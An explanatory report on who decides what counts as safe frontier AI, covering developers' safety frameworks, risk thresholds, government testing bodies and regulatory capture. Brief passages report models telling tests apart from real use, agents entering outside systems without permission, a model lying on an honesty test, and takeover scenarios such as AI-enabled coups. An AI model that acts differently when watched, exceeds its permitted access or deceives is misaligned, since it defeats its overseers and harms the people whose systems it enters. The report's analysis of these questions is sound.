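# Who decides what counts as safe AI: control over definitions, standards and access

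## The decisions behind the word "safe"

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable in existence at the time. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A model's developer is the company that trains it and controls its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before a developer offers a new model to customers, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. In most places, the developer still makes that decision. Governments, testing organisations, standards bodies and courts have smaller roles in it, and during 2026 the US government has sought a larger one.

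Some of the disagreement over these decisions is about facts, such as what a model can do and how often it goes wrong. But two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is safe, because calling it safe also means deciding which harms count, how much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it.

### Measuring risk and accepting it

*Risk and uncertainty*, published by Oxford University Press, explains that engineers often define the risk of an unwanted event as its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million is then a risk of $10,000. Better data can improve the estimates of the probability and the harm, but it can't settle whether a $10,000 risk is too high.

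People who write safety standards openly accept that safety depends on a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk* quotes a guide which states that absolute safety is impossible because some risk always remains, and that "Safety is achieved by reducing risk to a tolerable level." A product can therefore become safe, or stop being safe, without changing, if the people with the authority to decide what is tolerable change their minds.

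In some older industries, a public authority has written down how much risk is tolerable as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, the usual principle is to keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These numbers are officials' choices rather than scientific findings, and outsiders can read them and object.

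Frontier AI has very few such numbers. A threshold is the level of capability, computing power or expected harm at which a rule or policy requires extra safeguards or a halt. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly set theirs by capability, a proxy that captures what a model could help someone do but often leaves out how likely anyone is to do it and how much damage would follow. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do when those dangers appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one of these frameworks for the developer's risk tolerance. The developer refused to accept certain risks of "severe harm" but did not define "severe", and it mentioned "acceptable" risk several times in terms the paper judged "vague and discretionary". The paper points out that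 the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers released them anyway, with additional safeguards. That may have been the right call, but it was a judgement about how much risk to accept, and a more cautious body with the same evidence could have kept the models back. The report also finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Decisions about release may therefore have to rely more on judgement in future.

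### One model, several verdicts

A model that is very good at finding flaws in software, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, can help a defender patch a flaw or an attacker use it to break in. The search is much the same in both cases, so a developer cannot easily remove the attacking skill and keep the defending one.

People who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether a model is safe. The head of security at a large software company may well call it safe. Her staff can patch within days, and if a rival is going to release something similar in a few months, the model adds little to the danger she already faces. She is judging marginal risk, the difference a model makes against some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues see a problem when a whole industry reasons this way, because developers pick different baselines, sometimes each other's models, and total risk can rise while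 each release looks harmless. The manager of a rural hospital with old equipment and no security staff could call the same model unsafe, at least until someone has used it to repair the hospital's own systems.

Agreeing on the probabilities would not settle the dispute either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full release would prevent $3 billion a year in losses from ordinary break-ins but carry a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack on the power grid. The expected harm from the attack is 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, so the expected net benefit is $2 billion a year. Someone who adds up costs and benefits would release the model. But a person who thinks, as aviation regulators do, that disasters need a separate limit might allow at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year. The risk from the release is 100 times that limit, so they would reject it despite the $3 billion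 benefit.

One compromise is restricted access, which gives only chosen users a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards. Suppose that restricting the model to vetted defenders cuts the chance of the grid attack to one in 1,000 and keeps half the benefit. The net gain is $1.5 billion minus $0.1 billion in expected losses, or $1.4 billion. Both people can do the arithmetic correctly and still object, one because full release has a higher net gain and the other because the risk is still ten times their ceiling.

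The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The savings go mostly to organisations able to use the model, while a failed power grid hurts everyone connected to it, possibly in a country where nobody had a say. Governments also distinguish between groups of people. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). A ban by nationality makes sense only if the same model can be acceptable for some people to use and unacceptable for others.

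### The people and bodies involved

Developers come first because they have the model, the staff and usually the only complete set of test results. Evaluators are people or bodies that test what a model can do or how it behaves. Some are private, such as the nonprofit METR, and two belong to governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute and, after more than one renaming, is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An auditor, by contrast, is an outside body that checks whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard.

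Standards organisations write consensus standards, which are technical rules produced through open drafting, comment and agreement among interested parties. Legislators can make a rule binding and can give an agency blocking power, the legal authority to stop a model's release or have the model withdrawn. Courts decide whether everyone else has acted within the law, usually after the event. The public bears many of the consequences but has almost no formal role beyond voting.

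Proposals for making AI safer differ widely on who should make the decisions. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals on why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. OpenAI's 2023 proposal gave nearly every task to a team inside the company, with some help from invited outside testers and a deployment board shared with Microsoft. Three civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, published a plan the same year. It gave the main roles to Congress, federal agencies and independent auditors with full access to data, and left developers to demonstrate that they were complying.

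### Seven decisions, in order

Splitting "who governs" further is helpful because a body can control one part of the decision and have no say in another. The table lists the main holders of each part at the end of 2026.

| Decision | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the danger | Developers; the president, for hacking | Legislators, with detail in a code of practice | Developers |
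| Set the threshold | Developers; the NSA director, for hacking | Legislators, for computing power; developers, for acceptable risk | Developers |
| Test | Developers; CAISI and private evaluators by agreement | Developers; the EU's AI Office can also test | Developers; UK AISI by agreement |
| Release or withhold | Developers, under federal pressure | Developers; the European Commission can demand withdrawal | Developers |
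| Grant access | Developers, with some federal vetting | Developers | Developers |
| Write shared standards | Private standards bodies and a federal institute, NIST | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | British and international standards bodies |
| Amend or overrule | President, Congress, courts; states, though Washington contests this | EU legislators and courts | Parliament; courts, on legality |

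The order matters because each decision narrows the ones after it. If nobody has named a danger, nobody sets a threshold or runs a test for it. For example, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking ability passes a classified benchmark. A model with modest hacking ability but a strong ability to design pathogens would fall outside the category, however well the NSA ran its tests.

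The American column is also the hardest to fill in accurately. Formally, developers may release what they like, since the order disclaims any mandatory licence and government review is voluntary. But Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the federal government had vetted. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The last row is also unsettled. California has passed its own frontier AI law, while a presidential order of December 2025 aims to preempt or penalise burdensome state rules, according to the law firm DWT (2025), which expected the states to fight any concrete step.

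The EU has put the most into law. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models directly, and the accompanying code of practice calls for developers to set risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but developers still choose the acceptable level of risk. British policy sorts AI by the sector that uses it, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and a model that works in every sector fits awkwardly into any of them. This partly explains why the same word appears so often in the British column.

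### Four yardsticks for a decider

Whoever decides what counts as safe AI needs competence, independence, legitimacy and speed. No current candidate seems to have all four, and some ways of increasing one considerably reduce another.

Competence means having the knowledge, staff and access to get the answer right. Developers do well on this measure, and governments mostly do not. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has had no permanent leader for months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. This competence helps with measuring risk, but an engineer who knows exactly how a model finds software flaws has no special knowledge of how many blackouts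 a country should be willing to risk.

A decider is independent if it neither gains nor loses by the answer. A developer deciding on its own release isn't independent, since it earns money by saying yes. Paying an outsider to decide doesn't necessarily help. Lorica recalls the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities while the banks behind those securities paid their fees. Government bodies can lack independence too. ABC News reports that officials at CAISI have recently had to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear someone could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others in the report argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which would make it more competent but somewhat less independent. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a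 political committee aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A donation doesn't prove that anyone changed a decision, but such ties lead people to suspect regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve the firms they cover.

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions for the people they affect, and expertise alone does not confer it. An elected legislature has a claim to it, and an agency has a less direct claim if it acts under a statute, publishes its reasons and answers to a court. A multistakeholder arrangement, which gives companies, governments, researchers and civil society each a formal part in the decision, is another route to legitimacy. The current American process is particularly weak on publication, and people can hardly consent to a threshold they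 are not allowed to read. The administration finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. By Conner's account, it was still unpublished in mid-October. The companies have a legitimacy problem too. In a September 2026 poll that The Straits Times cites, 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. This is evidence of distrust, but it does not show whom the respondents would rather have in charge.

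Judged by speed, developers do best and legislatures worst. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Because capabilities grow quickly and evidence about risks arrives slowly, acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. A faster decision is also not always better. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that this is too short to identify the risks. But 30 days may be too long for a hospital waiting to use the model to find its own flaws before an attacker does. Speed also matters after release, if a decider learns that it was wrong and has to withdraw the model. If the developer has already published the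 weights, anyone may have a copy, and nobody can recall every copy.

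## How the first developer to reach a new capability comes to set the rules

The first developer to reach a new capability often has a large part in setting the rules for others, though no law gives it that right. When a danger is new, one company may have the only model that poses it, most of the test results and the only written plan for dealing with it. Governments then borrow from the company's documents, rely on its evidence, treat its habits as good practice and recruit from the same small pool of people as the company.

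### The first written policy becomes the template

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI company. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. At each level, Anthropic promised not to deploy a model that showed certain dangerous capabilities, or train a more powerful one, until particular safeguards were in place. The company credited the idea to ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR, which, unlike Anthropic, had no frontier model of its own to hold back. Anthropic's chief executive spent 10% to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, according to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023).

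The British government, which hosted that summit, had asked companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. It also issued a list of what such policies might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Under the first of its nine processes, "responsible capability scaling", a company sets thresholds in advance, attaches safeguards to each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. Officials asked for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. But they mandated nothing, and wrote that companies were "best placed" to decide which practices applied to them. Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which presented its existing policy under the government's heading. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Scaling* compared that policy with the British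 guidance, and its main recommendations included thresholds that outsiders could verify.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish frameworks of this kind. The UK government said the companies would define for themselves when a risk became "intolerable", with input from their home governments "as appropriate". At the close of the summit, 27 countries agreed to start developing shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. California's 2025 law, SB 53, then required large developers to publish frameworks. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

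Anthropic's voluntary policy became a model for legislation in about two years. Governments mostly copied its form, in which the developer names a dangerous capability, chooses a threshold and promises a response. Officials who start from that form will argue about where to set the threshold, but are less likely to ask whether capability is the right thing to measure or whether the developer should be choosing at all. Anthropic had also limited its policy to catastrophic risks, so a faithful copy would leave out harms such as discrimination.

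Anthropic did not have a clear lead in capability when it wrote the policy. Six months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which most people considered the stronger model. Writing the first usable policy seems to have mattered more here than building the most powerful model.

### Who has the evidence

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model that could find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Anthropic shared it with selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Until another developer built something comparable, outsiders could study the danger only with Anthropic's permission.

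In June, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic wrote that its typical engineer was producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and that the length of tasks its models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Goldstein uses these figures to argue for international controls, and thinks Anthropic understated the risks. Anthropic also argued that a coordinated slowdown would probably be good. Its figures may be accurate, but Anthropic selected them, and a legislator who wanted to check its argument had to start with them.

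Embarrassing evidence tends to come out more slowly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year, according to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Developers do volunteer some bad news. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Even so, the developer has the logs, so it usually knows first and has considerable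 control over when others find out.

### From company practice to "state of the art"

Technical detail goes out of date, so legislators often keep it out of the law and require whatever counts as good current practice. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for example, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". In an old industry, thousands of firms and engineers determine what that phrase means. Where there are only a handful of developers, one of them can shift its meaning by adopting a practice and publishing a description of it. This can raise the standard for everyone, but a developer can also excuse skipping a test by truthfully saying that nobody else runs it.

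Embedded evaluators show how quickly a practice can spread. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). They accepted four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a separate internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was describing the accord as advocating "similar steps" and listing embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

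The similarity is fairly loose. An outside auditor could satisfy the accord, as Mascellino describes it, without having a desk at the company or seeing a model in training. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which the accord suggests might eventually become law. If Congress makes them law, it may start from a text the six companies wrote. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

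### Access, staff and regulatory capture

A regulator that can't build a frontier model needs developers to let it examine theirs, and it needs staff who can understand them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every release.

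Some agencies also depend on developers for help with their own work. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to conduct offensive cyber operations. If the reports are right, the agency relies on Anthropic's staff while its director decides whether models from Anthropic and its competitors count as covered frontier models. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but the benchmark is classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

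People also move between the two sides. Singer and colleagues' report, which advises California on implementing SB 53, names 18 writers and advisers. By its publication in November 2026, one writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had moved to Anthropic, another to a California state agency, and one adviser, Dean Ball, to OpenAI. The report discloses every move, and none of them shows that anyone slanted the advice. But they do show that the field is small, and a state that wants expert advice on regulating frontier developers may have to take it from people those developers would like to hire.

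Pay makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's employees and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator's salary matches theirs, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in the company. Even a carefully balanced board may not stay independent. FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports persistent concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors' own conflicts of interest gradually change the board's priorities.

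Some critics who warn of regulatory capture in AI expect rules so loose that they restrain nobody, while others expect rules so demanding that only the largest companies can comply. Either would suit the leading developers. A duty to host embedded evaluators, for instance, would cost Anthropic little, because it already hosts them, but could be a serious expense for a small competitor. A rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be a good rule, just as strict maintenance laws would benefit both an airline with excellent maintenance and its passengers. It seems more useful to ask whether a body with no commercial interest would have written roughly the same rule, and whether such a body can change it later.

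### A lead nobody can challenge

This influence depends on other people's cooperation, since a government can refuse to copy a policy or can hire different advisers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a more extreme possibility, in which one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources great enough to let it dominate the world completely. Its owners would no longer need to persuade regulators. Bostrom thought the danger depended on how fast AI improved once it neared human ability. Several projects would probably go through the change together if it took decades, but the first could finish before the second began if it took days.

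OpenAI's 2018 Charter addressed a milder version of this worry, that a late-stage race to build artificial general intelligence would leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise would make a race somewhat less intense, but it would also increase the leader's advantage by turning a rival into a helper. And OpenAI would judge whether the other project met the description. Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently winning the race. OpenAI nevertheless launched products on 29 September 2026 and, as Basu notes, was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it can say that nobody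 has met the conditions.

Anyone attempting a coup has so far needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack. The paper warns about heads of state as well as company executives, so moving control from a developer to a president would not remove the danger.

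So far, no developer has held a lead long enough to set the rules this way. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. By mid-July, officials had improvised restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of similar fears about hacking, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This suggests a lead of about three months, although the two models may not have been equally capable. Goldstein thinks America's advantage over China could be short-lived too, since it depends mainly on better access to computing power.

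Governments can also overrule a developer, as the Commerce Department did when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could have ignored the order.

A short lead would become more valuable if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research goes ten times faster once a developer's model reaches a certain level, and that its closest rival is three months behind. By the time the rival reaches that level, the leader will have done 30 months of work at the old pace. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been driving much faster progress since roughly the summer. The recent record of three-month leads is therefore good evidence about the present balance of power but weaker evidence about the next few years. But a developer doesn't need a long lead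 to publish the first policy.

### The case against private control

Critics approach private control from different directions, but most of their points fit into a single argument:

1. A developer profits from deciding that its own model is safe.
2. It holds most of the evidence and chooses how much of it to publish.
3. Outsiders therefore often can't find its mistakes in time to correct them.
4. The people who would suffer the harm never authorised the developer to accept risks for them.
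5. Early rules tend to last, even when they turn out badly.

If all this is true, developers should not have the final say, and taking it away from them will get harder with time.

Nobody seriously disputes the conflict of interest, but it is unclear how much it distorts decisions. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere about the risks but observes that he isn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. But Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Developers evidently make some sacrifices for safety, but they also decide when a sacrifice has become too great.

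Outside evaluators are supposed to deal with secrecy and uncorrected error. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without such backing, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is probably the most practical of Karpf's objections, because a contract or statute could stop a developer from dismissing an evaluator who finds something unwelcome.

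Even if developers made no mistakes, they would still lack a mandate to set the rules. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for ensuring that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. In *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos wants democracies to build the institutions to oversee these companies. Görgen points out that under the White House accord, no public authority receives reports or imposes sanctions, and governments in the Global South can only watch. WACC's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* describes a similar imbalance, in which dominant technology companies control access, have an outsized voice in setting agendas and influence the rules.

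In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls the leading companies' request for relief from competition law an attempt to form a "cartel". He supports his argument about early rules with two examples. In the first, he writes that the SEC designated three firms as recognised credit rating agencies in 1975 without publishing criteria for anyone else to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and Lorica cites their mortgage ratings as a warning. The second is the exemption from competition law that European carmakers obtained in 1985, after arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for manufacturers to give up control over who sold and serviced them.

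Gomez slightly simplifies the history of the rating agencies. The SEC admitted several more firms in between, but mergers brought the number back to three. This weakens the claim that new firms were kept out, but not the claim that an early choice shaped the market for decades. Singer and colleagues likewise expect California's first decisions about SB 53 to affect how the state manages AI risk for years.

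Gomez has a stake in this debate because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, and strict rules could substantially hurt its business. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Cohere signed an open letter supporting models with freely available weights and that Anthropic did not. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he does not want a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of them, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

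The leading companies reply that they are asking for outside control. Amodei told the 2023 summit that policies like Anthropic's were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, he now wants a federal agency that can block a release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body modelled on FINRA. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want independent testing before release.

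This makes it hard to accept Karpf's broader charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Few companies that wanted only self-regulation would ask for an agency able to stop their products. Karpf's narrower complaint is more persuasive. He says Amodei wants the government to make the whole industry adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already follows. An agency with full power to block a model could still apply a test that the leading developer had largely written.

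### The case for private control

The strongest argument for letting developers set the rules is that they know the most about the systems. Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 has companies design their own risk management partly because they hold much of the relevant expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. This division of work seems sensible as long as the checking is real. Developers' expertise is a reason to let them draft the rules, but it does little to settle who should approve the final version.

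Developers can also act faster than governments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Anthropic's first policy took about three months of intensive work and was in force before any government had binding rules for frontier models. A company can also quickly revise such a policy when it turns out to be wrong, but it can weaken one just as quickly.

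Some people distrust governments more than companies, and recent events give them reasons. Goldstein notes that the Commerce Department cited only undefined national security concerns for its order in June. Ramos describes how the US defence department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards against using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In that dispute, the developer wanted stricter limits than the government did. Koonin adds that frontier research is published, computing power is for sale, and no single country can decide which capabilities exist. This is a reason to doubt that one government can control AI development, but the same doubt applies to one company's policy.

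Amodei's main argument for having a careful developer in the lead is the "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The 16 companies at Seoul are some evidence that practices spread, but governments were pressing them too. His account of recruitment is from memory, and he has a stake in the argument.

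The race to the top probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a policy. It seems less likely to work when safety means giving up a lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may become necessary, but that no company can risk starting one alone. Anthropic conceded in its June report that whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead". Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if it ever becomes necessary. Their request suggests that they doubt competition over safety will be enough.

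## Defining the danger and setting the threshold

Before setting a threshold, someone has to decide which dangers need one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but their lists otherwise differ. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules instead. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. In 2025, Anthropic listed hacking as a danger that might need a threshold, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, doesn't set one. Six weeks later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

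Some developers have no capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025 and found such thresholds in nine and conditions for halting a model's development in eight.

Once a danger is on the list, a company or legislature can set the threshold by what a model can do, how much computing power was used to train it, or how much harm its release would probably cause.

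### Drawing the line by capability

Most developers define a threshold by describing in words what a model would have to be able to do. The table compares the hacking thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected from three companies with the one in Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The last column applies each company's wording to Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts when UK AISI tested it.

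| Developer | Hacking threshold | Mythos Preview under that wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | High |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Depends on an estimate of harm |
| Meta (February 2025) | "Critical": would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, for example through automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks | Depends on what other tools can do |
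| Anthropic (February 2026) | None | Not classified |

OpenAI's threshold depends only on the model, while Google DeepMind's also depends on attackers and defenders. The same model could therefore count as High at OpenAI but fall below Google DeepMind's threshold if Google DeepMind expected defenders to stop most of the extra attacks.

Meta's threshold covers only models that "uniquely" enable a harm, so other companies' releases can make it harder to reach even if Meta doesn't change it. Once one company releases a model that can break into well-protected networks, the next such model no longer uniquely enables those break-ins. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that a rival's release in 2026 doesn't change.

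In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that could complete the simulated attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered nothing in the company's policy, which they take as a reason for common thresholds. But Anthropic, which had no threshold to cross, was the more cautious of the two, since it kept its model from the general public. A threshold lets outsiders predict what a company should do and complain if it does something else, but it evidently doesn't make the company more careful than its competitors.

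Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for hacking. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model's success rate on the full simulated attack was distinguishable from zero, using a fixed number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a developer could make a model look safer by stopping the test early.

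They also require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky attempt doesn't decide the matter. This doesn't help, because one success proves that the true rate isn't zero, so their method puts the lower end above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. The opposite error is also likely, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten attempts with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. More attempts would reduce that error, but a rule that allowed for luck would need a threshold above zero, and someone would have to choose it.

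For biological weapons, the companies' wording is more alike. OpenAI's High level covers help to "novice" actors, Anthropic's lower threshold covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind's covers help to "low to medium resourced actors". The companies still classified their models differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, although it said it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic made a similar provisional decision about Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Gemini may have been less dangerous, but each company relied largely on its own tests, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the models differed or some companies were more cautious.

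The companies have also set thresholds for the speed of AI research that are precise enough to compare numerically. Anthropic's is roughly a doubling of the normal rate of progress over a year, while OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both amount to 12 months' worth of extra progress, calculated as (2 − 1) × 12 for Anthropic and (5 − 1) × 3 for OpenAI.

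Anterola and colleagues tried this on Mythos Preview, using a combined score from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in 357 days during 2024 and early 2025. They also gained 16 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, but in 134 days, about 2.7 times as fast. That is well below OpenAI's threshold of five times but above Anthropic's threshold of two. However, Anthropic also requires that AI could plausibly be responsible for much of the acceleration, and 134 days is much less than a year.

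Precise wording doesn't prevent arguments about when a threshold applies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how Elon Musk's company xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and said the rule didn't cover coding models.

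OpenAI had a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High for hacking. Critics said this classification also required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI called the wording of the requirement ambiguous and said those safeguards were for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded the wording wasn't ambiguous. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the question before the model shipped.

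### Drawing the line by computing power

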